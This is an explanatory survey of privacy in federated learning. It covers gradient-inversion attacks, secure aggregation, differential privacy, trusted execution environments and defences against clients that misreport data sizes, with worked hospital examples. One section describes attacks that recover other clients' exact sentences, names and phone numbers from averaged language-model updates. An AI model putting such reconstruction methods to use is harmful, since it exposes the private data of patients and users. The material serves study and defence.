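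Most of this work assumed a server that follows the procedure but studies what it receives. Since about 2022, researchers have also examined malicious servers, which alter the model they send out so that the updates reveal more. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, used a malicious server to recover exact rows from tables of data, including the answers the model was learning to predict. Tables had seemed less vulnerable than photographs or text, because an attacker cannot tell by looking whether a reconstructed row of numbers is right. Their method can certify which rows are correct, but it works only if clients accept the altered model without checking it. The clients in the study also took a single training step on all their data in each round. The result matters for hospitals because many of their records are tables.

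### Recovering sentences from an average

The attackers in these studies were servers. Shrikanth and colleagues instead examined a participant that follows the rules but tries to learn about the other clients. It never receives another client's update, but it receives the model before and after each round.

In the example round, client C saw w move from 2 to 2.35. Its own update contributed 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the other two hospitals must have contributed −0.25 between them. If client C knows the weights and the learning rate, it can work out that the 400 patients at clients A and B stayed 0.75 nights on average. In a federation of two hospitals, each could work out the other's exact average. This is possible even if the server does nothing wrong. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, would not prevent it, because client C uses only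 the new model.

Shrikanth and colleagues did the equivalent with language models. Clients trained all the parameters of an existing model (full fine-tuning) on film reviews, emails from the energy company Enron or medical texts. The models were Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, the largest, with 6 billion parameters. Between 4 and 32 other clients contributed to each average, each with 8 to 128 passages of at most 8 or 16 tokens in the main tests. The clients' gradients went into the average without added noise.

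The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences exactly, from averages covering up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. Three earlier attacks recovered none exactly, although they were designed for a server rather than a participant. The new attack also recovered names, phone numbers and a street address from the Enron emails.

The next table shows the results of changing one condition at a time. The test used Pythia-160M and four other clients, each of which contributed 32 passages from film reviews.

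| Condition | Sentences recovered exactly, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 100 |
| Data-size weights | 101 |
| Clipping, which limits the size of the gradients | 100 |
| Random noise, at every level tested | 0 |
| Adam optimiser on the server | 0 |

Data-size weights offered no protection, since they only change how strongly each client's data appear in the average. Recovery was also unchanged across 20 combinations of learning rates and numbers of local steps. The result for the Adam optimiser, which distorts the relative sizes of the gradients, is limited evidence of protection. Shrikanth and colleagues point out that an attack designed for Adam might still succeed.

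*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for a server that sees one client's gradient, and tests it with noise of the kind used for differential privacy. An earlier attack recovered almost nothing, but the new one still scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.001. So the failure of one attack at a given noise level does not show that the level is safe. Showing that requires a mathematical guarantee, which depends on adding enough noise.

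The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues becomes less effective as the average includes more sentences and as passages get longer. With 512 sentences in the average, it recovered about 41% to 43% of them, whether the extra sentences came from more clients or from larger batches. With much larger averages, recovery fell towards zero. In a small test, the attack recovered every passage of up to 48 tokens exactly, but with passages of 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it reported were wrong. The full method relies on a particular model design that GPT-2 and many other language models do not share. A reduced version reported 57 sentences from GPT-2, of which 38 were correct, and found nothing when the average contained 512 sentences.

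The risk of reconstruction is highest when a few organisations fine-tune a whole language model and share an update after a small batch of short texts. A Gboard round with 6,500 phones is far outside the range Shrikanth and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters, as NVIDIA's guide describes, is also a different case that would need its own test. As the two European authorities said in 2025, reconstruction usually succeeds for only part of the data, but in a small federation that part can be most of the sentences.

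### Must raw data stay on the client?

Researchers disagree about whether keeping raw data local is itself a privacy principle or only one way to satisfy the principles. The 2019 definition of federated learning by Kairouz and colleagues requires raw data to stay local. The definition that Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024 instead requires that clients keep full control over their data, which computations may use the data, and how well those computations anonymise their results. Five of the six people who wrote the 2024 paper also co-wrote the 2019 one, so the difference partly reflects researchers changing their minds.

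The strongest argument for keeping data local is that a client can enforce it alone. A hospital can set its firewall to keep patient records in, without having to understand or trust the hardware at the other end. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) contrasts federated learning with some archives of genetic data, which also leave records with each institution but transfer them to a shared computing environment once someone authorises an analysis. Keeping data local also means there is no central copy for a thief to steal or a new owner to use for something else.

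Keeping raw data on the client also limits the damage when other protections fail. An attacker who obtains updates still has to reconstruct the data from them, and may recover only some of it. Google's newer system instead uploads encrypted raw data to trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware meant to keep the data secret even from the operator. Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that hardware faults could expose private data even if everything else worked. Side channels, indirect clues such as how long a computation takes, could also expose it.

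The best counterargument is that keeping data on the phone does not determine who learns what. Research on gradient inversion shows that a phone can keep every message and still send an update that reveals some of them. In Google's older system, a phone's owner could inspect the program on the phone with considerable effort, but could not check what the server did with the updates. Daly and colleagues reported in 2026 that in the newer system, before uploading anything, a phone can check which programs may ever process its data, and outside auditors can read those programs.

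Moving the training off the phone also had practical benefits. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a keyboard model from the new system matched the production model on measures such as typing speed. Its privacy budget, which limits how much one phone's data can affect the model, was a third as large, so its protection was stronger. Most of this gain came from scheduling, because a server that holds all the uploads can spread each phone's contributions evenly over the rounds. The result shows that uploading data can improve anonymous aggregation, but not that TEEs are safer than phones.

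If a client mainly distrusts the operator's handling of updates, the TEE system offers checks that the older design lacked. If it mainly distrusts the hardware, or if the law forbids it to send out records even in encrypted form, keeping the records local is the better protection. The three hospitals could reasonably keep their records on site, because each has the staff to enforce that rule, but they would still need to protect the updates. In either case, as Daly and colleagues noted in 2024, the label "federated learning" has never been enough to describe a system's privacy. The operator has to explain how the system meets each principle.

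### What the principles imply for rewards

Clients may want a reward for taking part, and a fair reward usually depends on what each client contributed. Measuring that contribution requires learning about the client. The principles do not cover rewards, so the requirements below are inferred from them, not set by a regulator or research group.

1. A reward scheme may not require raw data. If the server had to inspect a client's records to put a price on them, the scheme would undo the data minimisation that justified federated learning. Under the 2024 definition, a client could let an approved program examine its data inside a TEE, but only if the client chose to.

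2. A scheme should not require the server to see single updates. A single update is the easiest target for gradient inversion, and scoring each update separately removes the protection that averaging gives. This is less strict than the rule on raw data, because a large hospital whose update covers thousands of patients might reasonably accept the risk.

3. A scheme must treat data size and cost as sensitive. The number of examples on a phone shows how much its owner types, and a hospital's costs may be a business secret. Exact counts also make other information more revealing. Suppose that client A admits one more patient, who stays 3 nights. Its count rises from 100 to 101 and its average from 0 to 3/101. A server that knows both counts and has worked out both averages from the updates can calculate 101 × 3/101 − 100 × 0 = 3, which is the new patient's stay.

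4. Payments count as released information. If client A receives one euro per example, a rise from €100 to €101 tells anyone who sees the payments that it has one more patient. A model can hide one client among many, but a payment goes to a single client, so averaging cannot protect it. Payments that depend on the quality of an update reveal something about the data as well, and an observer learns more with each round.

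5. Clients must remain free to refuse. Phone owners can opt out of training in both of Google's systems. Consent would mean little if a company made the keyboard worse for people who opted out, or if a hospital came to depend on the payments. Hospitals also receive the reward while their patients bear most of the privacy risk, so a payment to the hospital should not weaken any right that patients have to keep their records out of the training.

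## Protecting the updates while still computing a weighted average

The server needs only the weighted average of the updates, not the individual updates. Secure aggregation lets it see only the sums used to compute that average. Differential privacy limits what the average, and every model built from it, can reveal about one client. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) hide the computation from the company that runs the servers. Data-size weights work unchanged with secure aggregation, but they make differential privacy harder to provide for whole clients.

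### A weighted average from two sums

Client k can multiply its update Δ_k by n_k itself and submit the product together with n_k. The server adds up the products, adds up the counts and divides one total by the other:

average update = Σ_k n_k Δ_k / Σ_k n_k.

Suppose that the server sends out w = 0 and each hospital takes one local step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Client | Examples n_k | Update | n_k × update |
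|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 0.1 | 30 |
| C | 600 | 0.4 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 270 |

The two totals give 270/1,000 = 0.27, the same new model that the server would compute from the separate updates. If client B does not answer, the totals are 240 and 700 and the result is about 0.34. Dividing by the smaller total rescales the weights over the clients that answered. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system for phones, presents Federated Averaging as the same two sums, although its pseudocode counts a client's batches instead of its examples.

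Some corrections for uneven local work also need only sums. In FedNova, each client divides its update by its number of local steps u_k, multiplies the result by n_k, and submits it along with n_k u_k. The q-fair method needs only the totals of the scaled updates and the steepness numbers. The learned weights of Nakai-Kasai and Wadayama need more than sums, because the server has to compare each client's model with the average.

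### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol that lets a server add up vectors from many phones without learning any single vector. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its vector and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel when the server adds the submissions. The sums wrap round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so a masked number is equally likely to take any value and reveals nothing on its own.

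Let the limit be 10,000. Clients A and B share the mask 7,215, A and C share 4,608, and B and C share 9,350. In each pair, the alphabetically first client adds the mask.

| Client | n_k × update | Masks | Submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | + 7,215 + 4,608 | 1,823 |
| B | 30 | − 7,215 + 9,350 | 2,165 |
| C | 240 | − 4,608 − 9,350 | 6,282 |
| Total | 270 | 0 | 10,270, which wraps to 270 |

The hospitals mask their example counts in the same way, with fresh random numbers, and the server obtains 1,000.

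Each pair of clients needs one mask for every parameter in the neural network, which would be far too much data to exchange. The pair instead agrees on a short secret through Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard way for two parties to derive a shared secret from messages that others can read. Both clients then expand the secret into the same long sequence of random-looking numbers. The server can relay the messages because reading them does not reveal the secret.

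The limit must be larger than any possible total, and data-size weights make the totals larger. A limit of 10,000 would be enough for the three hospitals, but 20 hospitals with 600 patients each have a total count of 12,000, which would wrap to 2,000 and make the average update six times too large. An engineer therefore has to set a maximum n_k in advance. The protocol also works only with whole numbers, so clients scale and round their updates before masking them.

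### When a client drops out

If client B disappears after agreeing on its masks, the server receives 1,823 + 6,282 = 8,105 instead of 240, because the masks that A and C share with B have not cancelled. To prevent this, every client splits its secret key into pieces at the start and gives one to each of the others. Any t pieces are enough to rebuild the key, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it. The server collects pieces of B's key from the remaining clients, recomputes B's masks and removes them.

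This is unsafe if client B was only slow, because once the server has B's masks, it can unmask the late submission: 2,165 + 7,215 − 9,350 = 30. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each client add a second mask, known only to itself, and split that mask into pieces as well. The other clients reveal pieces of a client's key if it dropped out, or pieces of its second mask if its submission arrived. An honest client never reveals both kinds for the same client, so a slow submission stays hidden.

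The threshold t has to exceed half the number of clients if the server might lie about who dropped out. With three hospitals, t can be 2, and the round can still finish if one drops out. If one hospital might also collude with the server, t has to be 3, and a single dropout then stops the round.

The protocol needs more computation and communication than plain averaging, especially when clients drop out. In a simulation by Bonawitz and colleagues with 500 clients and 100,000 numbers per client, the server needed 2 seconds of computation without dropouts, 62 seconds when 10% of clients dropped out and 143 seconds at 30%. For about a thousand clients and a million 16-bit numbers, each client sent and received 1.73 times as much data as it would have sent without protection.

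*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* reports that 6% to 10% of the participating phones dropped out, and that the server usually selected 130% of the number it needed. The server's computation grew with the square of the number of phones, which limited the protocol to groups of a few hundred. Google therefore ran the protocol separately in each group and added the group totals without protection. Because the server could see each group's total, how well a phone's update was hidden depended on the size of its group rather than the whole round.

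### What the totals still reveal

Secure aggregation hides each participant's contribution but not the total. From the totals of 270 and 1,000 and the learning rate, the server can work out that the 1,000 patients stayed 2.7 nights on average. In a keyboard model, the server may learn from the total that someone in the group typed a particular word, but not who.

The protection disappears when only two clients take part, because each can subtract its own contribution from the totals. If clients A and C run a round alone, the weighted updates sum to 240 and the patient counts to 700. Client C can subtract its own 240 and 600, which leaves client A's update of 0 from 100 patients.

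The server can also learn about a single client by comparing rounds. Suppose that client B misses the second round, which starts from w = 0.27. The totals are now 221.1 and 700, and the server can work out that the patients at A and C stayed a total of 2,400 nights. The first round gave 2,700 nights for 1,000 patients, so client B must have 300 patients who stayed a total of 300 nights, although the server never saw its update. The subtraction is exact because the model is so simple, but the server can make the same kind of comparison in every round when the same few hospitals take part.

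A dishonest server could also group one real client with invented ones, so Bonawitz and colleagues require verified identities to protect against a server that breaks the rules. The masks also hide any false n_k that a dishonest client reports, so the server has to check data sizes by other means.

### Differential privacy for whole clients

Even a perfectly hidden update can leave traces in the finished model. Differential privacy limits those traces by making training random and requiring that one client's data hardly affect which models are likely to come out. Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ only in the presence of one client's data, and for any set S of possible models,

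Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, one client's participation can raise the probability of any result by about 10%, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. The term δ is a small allowance, such as one in a billion, for exceptions. The bound holds whatever else an observer knows.

Differential privacy can protect single examples or everything a client holds. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, chose to protect whole clients because a person may type the same sensitive phrase many times, so hiding one instance would not be enough. They made a private version of Federated Averaging, DP-FedAvg, which *DP-LAC* (2026) still calls the de facto algorithm for this purpose.

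1. The server selects each client independently with probability q.
2. Each selected client trains as usual and then clips its update. If the update is longer than a limit L, the client shrinks it to length L without changing its direction. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
3. The server multiplies each clipped update by a weight v_k between 0 and 1, adds them up and divides by qV, where V is the sum of the weights of all clients.
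4. The server adds random noise to every parameter.

The new model is

w_{t+1} = w_t + (1/(qV)) Σ_k v_k clip(Δ_k) + noise, with standard deviation z × L/(qV),

where the sum covers the selected clients. The quantity L/(qV) is the sensitivity, the most that one client can change the average. The engineer chooses the noise multiplier z, and a larger z gives a smaller ε. Each further round uses up more of the budget, because an observer who sees many models learns more than one who sees a single model. Random selection saves some of it, because the observer cannot be sure which rounds a client joined.

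The server divides by qV, the total weight it expects in a round. Ordinary averaging divides by the total weight of the clients that answered, so one extra client changes both the sum and the divisor, and the sensitivity bound that McMahan and colleagues could prove is twice as large. In their tests, the fixed divisor trained the model just as well. It also avoids publishing the exact number of examples in each round, which would reveal the size of a client that joined or left.

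### Why data-size weights need more noise

Suppose all three hospitals take part in every round, L = 1, and the weights are fixed at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Removing client C's update can change the average by up to 0.6, so the sensitivity is 0.6, compared with 0.33 for equal weights. The noise has to be scaled to the most influential client, so data-size weights need 1.8 times as much noise for the same privacy.

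The ratio is always the size of the largest client divided by the average size, here 600/333. If the heaviest typist on a keyboard app writes 100 times as much as the average user, data-size weights need 100 times as much noise as equal weights. Data-size weights also reduce the sampling noise in the average, but when a few clients are very large, this reduction is usually much smaller than the noise they add.

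Clipping also distorts the weights. Suppose the hospitals take one step of size 0.1 per round with data-size weights and a clipping limit L = 0.1. Client A's patients are far from the model's prediction, so at the point where training settles, clipping shrinks client A's update from 0.33 to 0.1, while client C's update is short enough not to be clipped. Training then settles at 3.33 instead of 2.7. A larger L reduces this bias but raises the noise in proportion. McMahan and colleagues tuned L by experiment and found that limits between 10 and 20 had little effect on training speed in their language model.

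### Capped weights, equal weights and limits on data

DP-FedAvg addresses this by capping each client's weight with v_k = min(n_k/cap, 1), so the weight grows with the client's data up to the cap and then stays at 1. The table gives the results for the hospitals when L = 1 and all three take part. The last column ignores noise and clipping.

| Cap (examples) | Share of A, B and C | Sensitivity | Best w |
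|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.60 | 2.70 |
| 300 | 14%, 43%, 43% | 0.43 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 33% each | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Capping the data size used to weight each client moves the objective from data-size weights towards equal weights, so the choice of cap affects which clients the model fits best as well as how much noise is added. If the cap is at or below the smallest client's data size, all weights are equal.

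Another option is to limit each client's data. McMahan and colleagues prepared a public collection of Reddit posts so that each of 763,430 users had exactly 1,600 tokens, which made all the weights equal to 1. Each selected user took 20 local steps, so the limit also removed the error that arises when large clients take more steps. A client with more data than the limit can draw a fresh sample each round, so none of its examples are permanently left out.

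A fourth possibility is to clip the weighted update, v_k Δ_k. The proof only requires v_k Δ_k to be short, not Δ_k itself. If each hospital limits the length of v_k Δ_k to 0.33, client C can still send an update of length up to 0.55. Its update of 0.4 in the example round would not be clipped, and the average would stay at 0.27 with a sensitivity of 0.33. The gain is smaller when large clients take more local steps, because their updates are then longer. McMahan and colleagues left this variant for later work.

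None of these remedies makes client-level privacy practical for three hospitals. Even with equal weights and L = z = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.33, while the model moves by only 0.17 in the first round. With a thousand hospitals of each size, the largest data-size weight would be 0.0006 and the noise would hardly matter.

Hospitals usually have more reason to protect single patients than whole clients, and this reverses which weights need less noise. Suppose each hospital clips the gradient of every patient to length 1 before averaging. With data-size weights, each patient can change the overall average by at most 1/1,000, whichever hospital treated them. With equal weights, a patient of client A can change it by 1/300, so the noise has to be more than three times as large. Data-size weights therefore need the least noise when the privacy guarantee covers one example, and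 equal weights need the least when it covers one client.

### More clients for the same accuracy

Noise in the average shrinks as more clients take part, so a large federation can protect privacy by using more computation instead of losing accuracy. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, noise of up to about 0.012 did little harm to the model's accuracy. With 100 users per round and L = 20, the sensitivity was 0.2, and noise of that size destroyed the model's accuracy. With 1,250 users per round and L = 15, the sensitivity fell to 0.012, which made the noise tolerable.

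In their best-known result, a model with ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹ predicted the next word correctly 17.5% of the time, about as often as one trained without privacy. That level of privacy would need about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, and roughly 60 times as much computation. The accuracy figure is an estimate, because they trained with 100 users per round and the noise level that 5,000 would allow. They checked this shortcut with one training run using 1,250 users per round, which gave almost the same accuracy.

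The guarantee depends on random selection, which a server cannot enforce when phones decide when to connect. Google's keyboard models therefore use a different method, DP-FTRL. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, explain that the server adds noise in one round and subtracts part of it in later ones. Each update is noisier than in DP-FedAvg, but the sum of the updates, which determines the model, is more accurate. Instead of selecting phones at random, the system limits how often each one takes part. For the first model, which was for Spanish, a phone had to wait at least 24 hours before taking part again.

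Google states these budgets as ρ, from a variant of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy. As with ε, a smaller ρ means a stronger guarantee. The Spanish model had ρ = 0.81, compared with 2.63 for the 2020 US census.

The server weights every phone equally when training the Gboard models. It adds up the clipped updates and divides by the planned number of phones, normally 6,500. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* compared 500 phones per round at z = 0.54 with 6,500 phones at z = 7. The noise in the average is the same, and accuracy was the same or slightly better with more phones, but the larger round gives a far stronger privacy guarantee. In US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the private models replaced neural networks trained without differential privacy. Users chose the suggestions about as often as before,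 with changes between −0.39% and +0.19%.

The formal guarantees are modest. For one group of Gboard models, ρ = 0.89 corresponds to ε = 9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so one phone could in principle change the probability of a result by a factor of about 8,000. This is a worst-case bound, not an estimate of what an attacker could achieve. McMahan and Thakurta argue that even a very loose privacy budget is a substantial improvement, because it requires the developer to limit every user's influence.

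### Who adds the noise

If the server adds the noise, the guarantee limits what people can learn from the resulting models, but the server still sees the exact updates. Google also used secure aggregation to train two of the Gboard models, for US English and Spanish, so the server saw only the exact total before adding noise to it. Training was notably slower, and rounding to whole numbers made the updates slightly longer, so the privacy calculation had to use a larger L.

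Clients that do not trust the server at all can each add enough noise to protect their own update before sending it. With n clients, the standard deviation of the noise in the average is then √n times as large as when a trusted party adds noise once to their total. Secure aggregation can replace the trusted party because the server sees only the total, so each client needs to add only a small share of the noise. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that groups of 1,024 clients would make the noise 32 times smaller than if each client protected itself alone.

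### Google's TEE system

The system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 moves both averaging and noise addition into trusted execution environments (TEEs), so the protection depends on which programs can decrypt the data that phones upload.

1. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs, and checks that a public log lists the service's software.
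2. The phone checks that the log also lists the access policy, which contains the full text of the training program and identifies the software that will run it.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE whose software matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model inside the TEE, adds noise and releases only the protected models.

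The keys expire after a set time, so nobody can decrypt the data later. The operator can see which uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain.

A dishonest operator might try to remove most of the noise by repeatedly crashing the program, restarting it from the same point and averaging the results, which would differ only in their noise. To prevent this, the key service records how far a run has got. If a program that releases a model every 10 rounds fails in round 206, it can resume from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

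Collecting the data first let the program use all 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model, compared with 8.5 million phones under the old system. Most available phones that did not upload in time had no suitable data.

Planning each phone's turns in advance reduced the noise needed to train an English model. With 11.8 million uploads, 5,000 rounds and 6,500 places per round, each phone needed at most three turns, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The old system could have given a phone up to eight turns, as little as 561 rounds apart. To reach ρ = 0.232, the new schedule needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

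In the live test described earlier, with 3.5 million phones in each group, the new system's English model maintained typing quality with a privacy budget of ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. It trained in three weeks instead of two months. This was the best model that Daly and colleagues tested from the new system, and the comparison covers only one language, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere. They also tried only one configuration per model, so further tuning might improve the results.

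A trusted execution environment (TEE) can apply data-size weights without showing the operator each client's example count n_k, because the program inside it can count the examples itself. The length of an encrypted upload can still indicate how much data it contains, unless phones pad their uploads to a common length. If the program weights large clients more heavily, it still has to add more noise to hide them.

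The hardware faults and side channels described earlier can still break the guarantee. Publishing the programs also helps only if someone competent reads them, because whoever writes each program is responsible for adding enough noise.

Model size is the other main limit. Google used as few as 14 machines for its models of up to 10 million parameters, but much larger models may need graphics processors (GPUs) inside the TEEs, and only the newest GPUs offer full TEE support. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that training language models entirely inside a TEE on ordinary processors took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as standard private training on GPUs. In the paper's own design, ordinary GPUs compute the gradients while a TEE adds the noise and checks a random sample of the work, which takes only 4.4% to 14.9% longer. This proves that a company added the noise it promised,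 but it would not replace Google's design, because the company's GPUs process the data unencrypted.

The table compares the protections. The noise in the third and fourth rows comes from the server.

| Protection | Who sees a client's raw data | Who sees its update and n_k | What the server operator sees of each round | What the finished model reveals about one client | Data-size weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
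| Plain FedAvg | the client | the client and the server | every update and count | no formal limit | work as usual |
| Secure aggregation | the client | the client, if enough others take part | the exact totals | no formal limit | work as usual, from two sums |
| Clipping and noise | the client | the client and the server | every clipped update | limited by the privacy budget | need more noise, so usually capped or equal |
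| Secure aggregation, clipping and noise | the client | the client, if enough others take part | the exact total of the clipped updates | limited by the privacy budget | need more noise, so usually capped or equal |
| TEEs, clipping and noise | the client and the approved program | the approved program | which uploads the program used, and the noisy models it releases | limited by the privacy budget | the program can count examples, but large weights still need more noise |

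## Checking the data sizes that clients report

The server weights each client's update by n_k, the number of examples the client reports. Only the client can check this number, because the server never sees the examples. A rule that keeps records inside a hospital, for instance, also prevents outsiders from counting them. With secure aggregation, the server does not see even the reported count.

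Suppose that client A reports 1,000 examples instead of 100 and is otherwise honest. The total rises to 1,900, and A's share of the weight rises from 10% to 53%. Training then settles at

(1,000 × 0 + 300 × 1 + 600 × 4) / 1,900 = 1.42

instead of 2.7. The loss on A's patients falls from 3.65 to 1.01, and the loss on C's rises from 0.85 to 3.33. The average loss over the 1,000 real patients rises from 1.31 to 2.12.

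A digital signature would prove who sent the count, but not that the count is right. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Fairis* about a method that weights clients by a fairness score that each client computes on its own data. The method protects the model only if clients report their scores honestly. FedNova has the same weakness, because a client that reports too few local steps gets too large a multiplier.

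### Why clients report wrong counts

A client may want to steer the model. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) analyses clients that each want a good estimate of their own average, while the server computes the average over all clients. If there are many clients and they can scale their contributions, they have an incentive, on average, to increase their own weight. In the hospital example, A wants predictions near 0 and C wants them near 4, so both gain by overstating their counts. If all three hospitals multiplied their counts by ten, the weights would not change, but if only A reported its true count, its share would fall to 1% and the model would settle at 2.97.

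A client may instead overstate its data size to get a larger reward. If the reward is one euro per example, A's false report earns it an extra €900, and the damage to the model is a side effect.

Other wrong counts are honest mistakes, like the duplicated records that would move the best w to 3.19. One hospital may count laboratory tests where the others count patients, or include records that its program later discards because values are missing. A shared counting rule prevents most of these mistakes, but it doesn't stop a client from deliberately reporting a false count.

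### Capping the weights

Robust averaging methods limit the damage from clients that send false updates. *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) points out that earlier work on these methods either ignored differences in data size or assumed that n_k was correct. A false count can defeat such a method. A weighted median, for example, picks the value with half of the total weight on either side, so clients with a minority of the weight cannot move it far. But once a false count gives client A 53% of the weight, the weighted median of the hospitals' values is A's own value, 0.

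Portnoy and colleagues proposed truncating the reported sizes before any averaging.

1. The operator assumes that at most a fraction α of the clients are dishonest.
2. The operator chooses α*, the largest share of the total weight that those clients may hold. For a weighted median, α* has to be below one half.
3. The server replaces every n_k by min(n_k, U). It picks the largest cap U at which the biggest clients, a fraction α of all clients, together hold at most α* of the weight.

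As long as there are no more dishonest clients than assumed, the rule guarantees that they cannot exceed α*, whatever sizes they report. Any other rule with this guarantee changes the reported sizes by at least as much in total. However, the rule also changes the objective, which moves closer to equal weights as the operator allows for more dishonest clients. In a very large federation, the server can use a random sample of reported sizes to check a proposed cap and still be confident that the limit holds.

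Suppose one of the three hospitals is dishonest and α* is 45%. If A is honest, the cap is 327 and reduces only client C's weight. If A reports 1,000, the cap rises to 736 and A gets 45% of the weight, the same share it would get by reporting a million. The table compares this rule with equal weights and with a fixed cap of 300 that the operator sets before training.

| Rule | A's weight if honest | A's weight if it reports 1,000 | Result if honest | Result if A reports 1,000 |
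|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, reported sizes | 10% | 53% | 2.70 | 1.42 |
| Average, truncated sizes | 14% | 45% | 2.21 | 1.65 |
| Average, fixed cap of 300 | 14% | 33% | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| Weighted median, reported sizes | 10% | 53% | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Weighted median, truncated sizes | 14% | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Truncation and the median together make A's lie harmless, but the median can be far from the average when clients are very different. Here the median is 1 and the average is 2.7.

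Portnoy and colleagues tested the truncation rule on the Shakespeare data and on digits that they divided very unevenly among 100 clients. In one test, a single attacker claimed 10 million examples and returned the negative of the server's model. In another, 10% of the clients did this and claimed a million each. When the reported sizes were used as weights, accuracy collapsed for every averaging method, including the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter. Truncation combined with either of these two methods lost almost no accuracy. Without an attack, truncation did as well as weighting by the full sizes, while ignoring data size lowered accuracy, most of all with the median.

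A false claim of a normal data size is harder to notice than a claim of 10 million examples. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) tested such claims in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, using clients that had 100 images but reported 2,500, the number that every other client had. A cap on reported sizes can't catch these clients, because 2,500 is normal. Accuracy fell under all four robust methods tested, and fell further as the share of clients making false claims grew. Some of the loss probably came from the missing images rather than the false weights.

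### Enforcing a cap on hidden numbers

Secure aggregation makes a cap on n_k harder to enforce because the client multiplies its update by n_k before masking the product. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that hiding updates complicates the usual checks on their length.

A client can exploit this without changing its count. In the example round that starts at w = 2, client A's honest submission is the product −100 and the count 100. If it submits −1,000 with the same count, the totals are −550 and 1,000, so the model moves to 1.45 instead of 2.35. If A does this in every round, training settles at 1.42, the same value as when A lies about its count. The operator therefore has to limit the length of the product n_k Δ_k as well as n_k.

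A zero-knowledge proof allows this because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *RoFL* (2021), each client proves that its hidden update is no longer than a set limit. With 262,000 parameters, the server needed 19 to 20 seconds per client to check the proofs and add up the hidden updates, and this time grew in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, a round would take about a minute with three hospitals and about 35 hours with 6,500 phones, although many machines could share the work. *Armadillo* (2025) also combines secure aggregation on a single server with proofs that the hidden inputs stay within bounds.

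The operator also has to choose the limit. *SLVR* (2025) sets it at a multiple of the median update length. Several parties compute this median together without any of them seeing an individual update.

Such proofs limit a client's influence but do not check its data size. In the example round, the limit would have to be at least 600 to allow client C's honest product. Client A could then submit −600, and the model would move to 1.85.

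### Equal weights

If the server weights all clients equally, it doesn't need n_k, so a false count has no effect. Equal weights also work with secure aggregation, because the server only has to divide the total by the number of clients.

The method is then vulnerable to false identities. If client A registered ten sites, there would be twelve equal clients and the model would settle at 5/12, or 0.42, which is worse than the result of A's false count. The operator therefore has to verify that each registered client is a separate hospital or phone.

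Another option is to weight clients by a score computed from their models. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) first identifies a cluster of benign clients, then gives each one the weight 1/(1 − c), where c is its similarity score. This method doesn't need a count of each client's data, but an honest client such as A could lose influence because its patients are unusual.

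### Estimating the size from the update

*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of a smaller exaggeration. In its simulation, 10 of 100 clients with different mixtures of image classes took part in each round, and one client claimed three times its real amount of data. If the ten clients were equally large, this would raise that client's weight from 10% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.58% with FedAvg, 3.79% with FedProx, 3.2% with SCAFFOLD and 3.51% with Ditto, a method that also trains a personal model for each client. Accuracy also varied more during training.

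Their remedy, FedDua, estimates the data size from the update, which grows with the number of local steps. For one pass over the data,

n_k ≈ batch size × update / (learning rate × average gradient × a).

The factor a is needed because updates and gradients are long lists of numbers, which do not divide neatly. A small extra network on the client predicts a. The server learns beforehand which values of a are normal and uses them to judge whether a reported size is plausible. It warns a client whose report looks false, uses the estimated size instead, and can exclude a client that keeps lying. With FedDua, accuracy was almost the same as when all clients reported honestly. Averaged over three datasets and four training methods, it was 3.17% higher than without the check. The extra network adds less than 10% to a client's computation.

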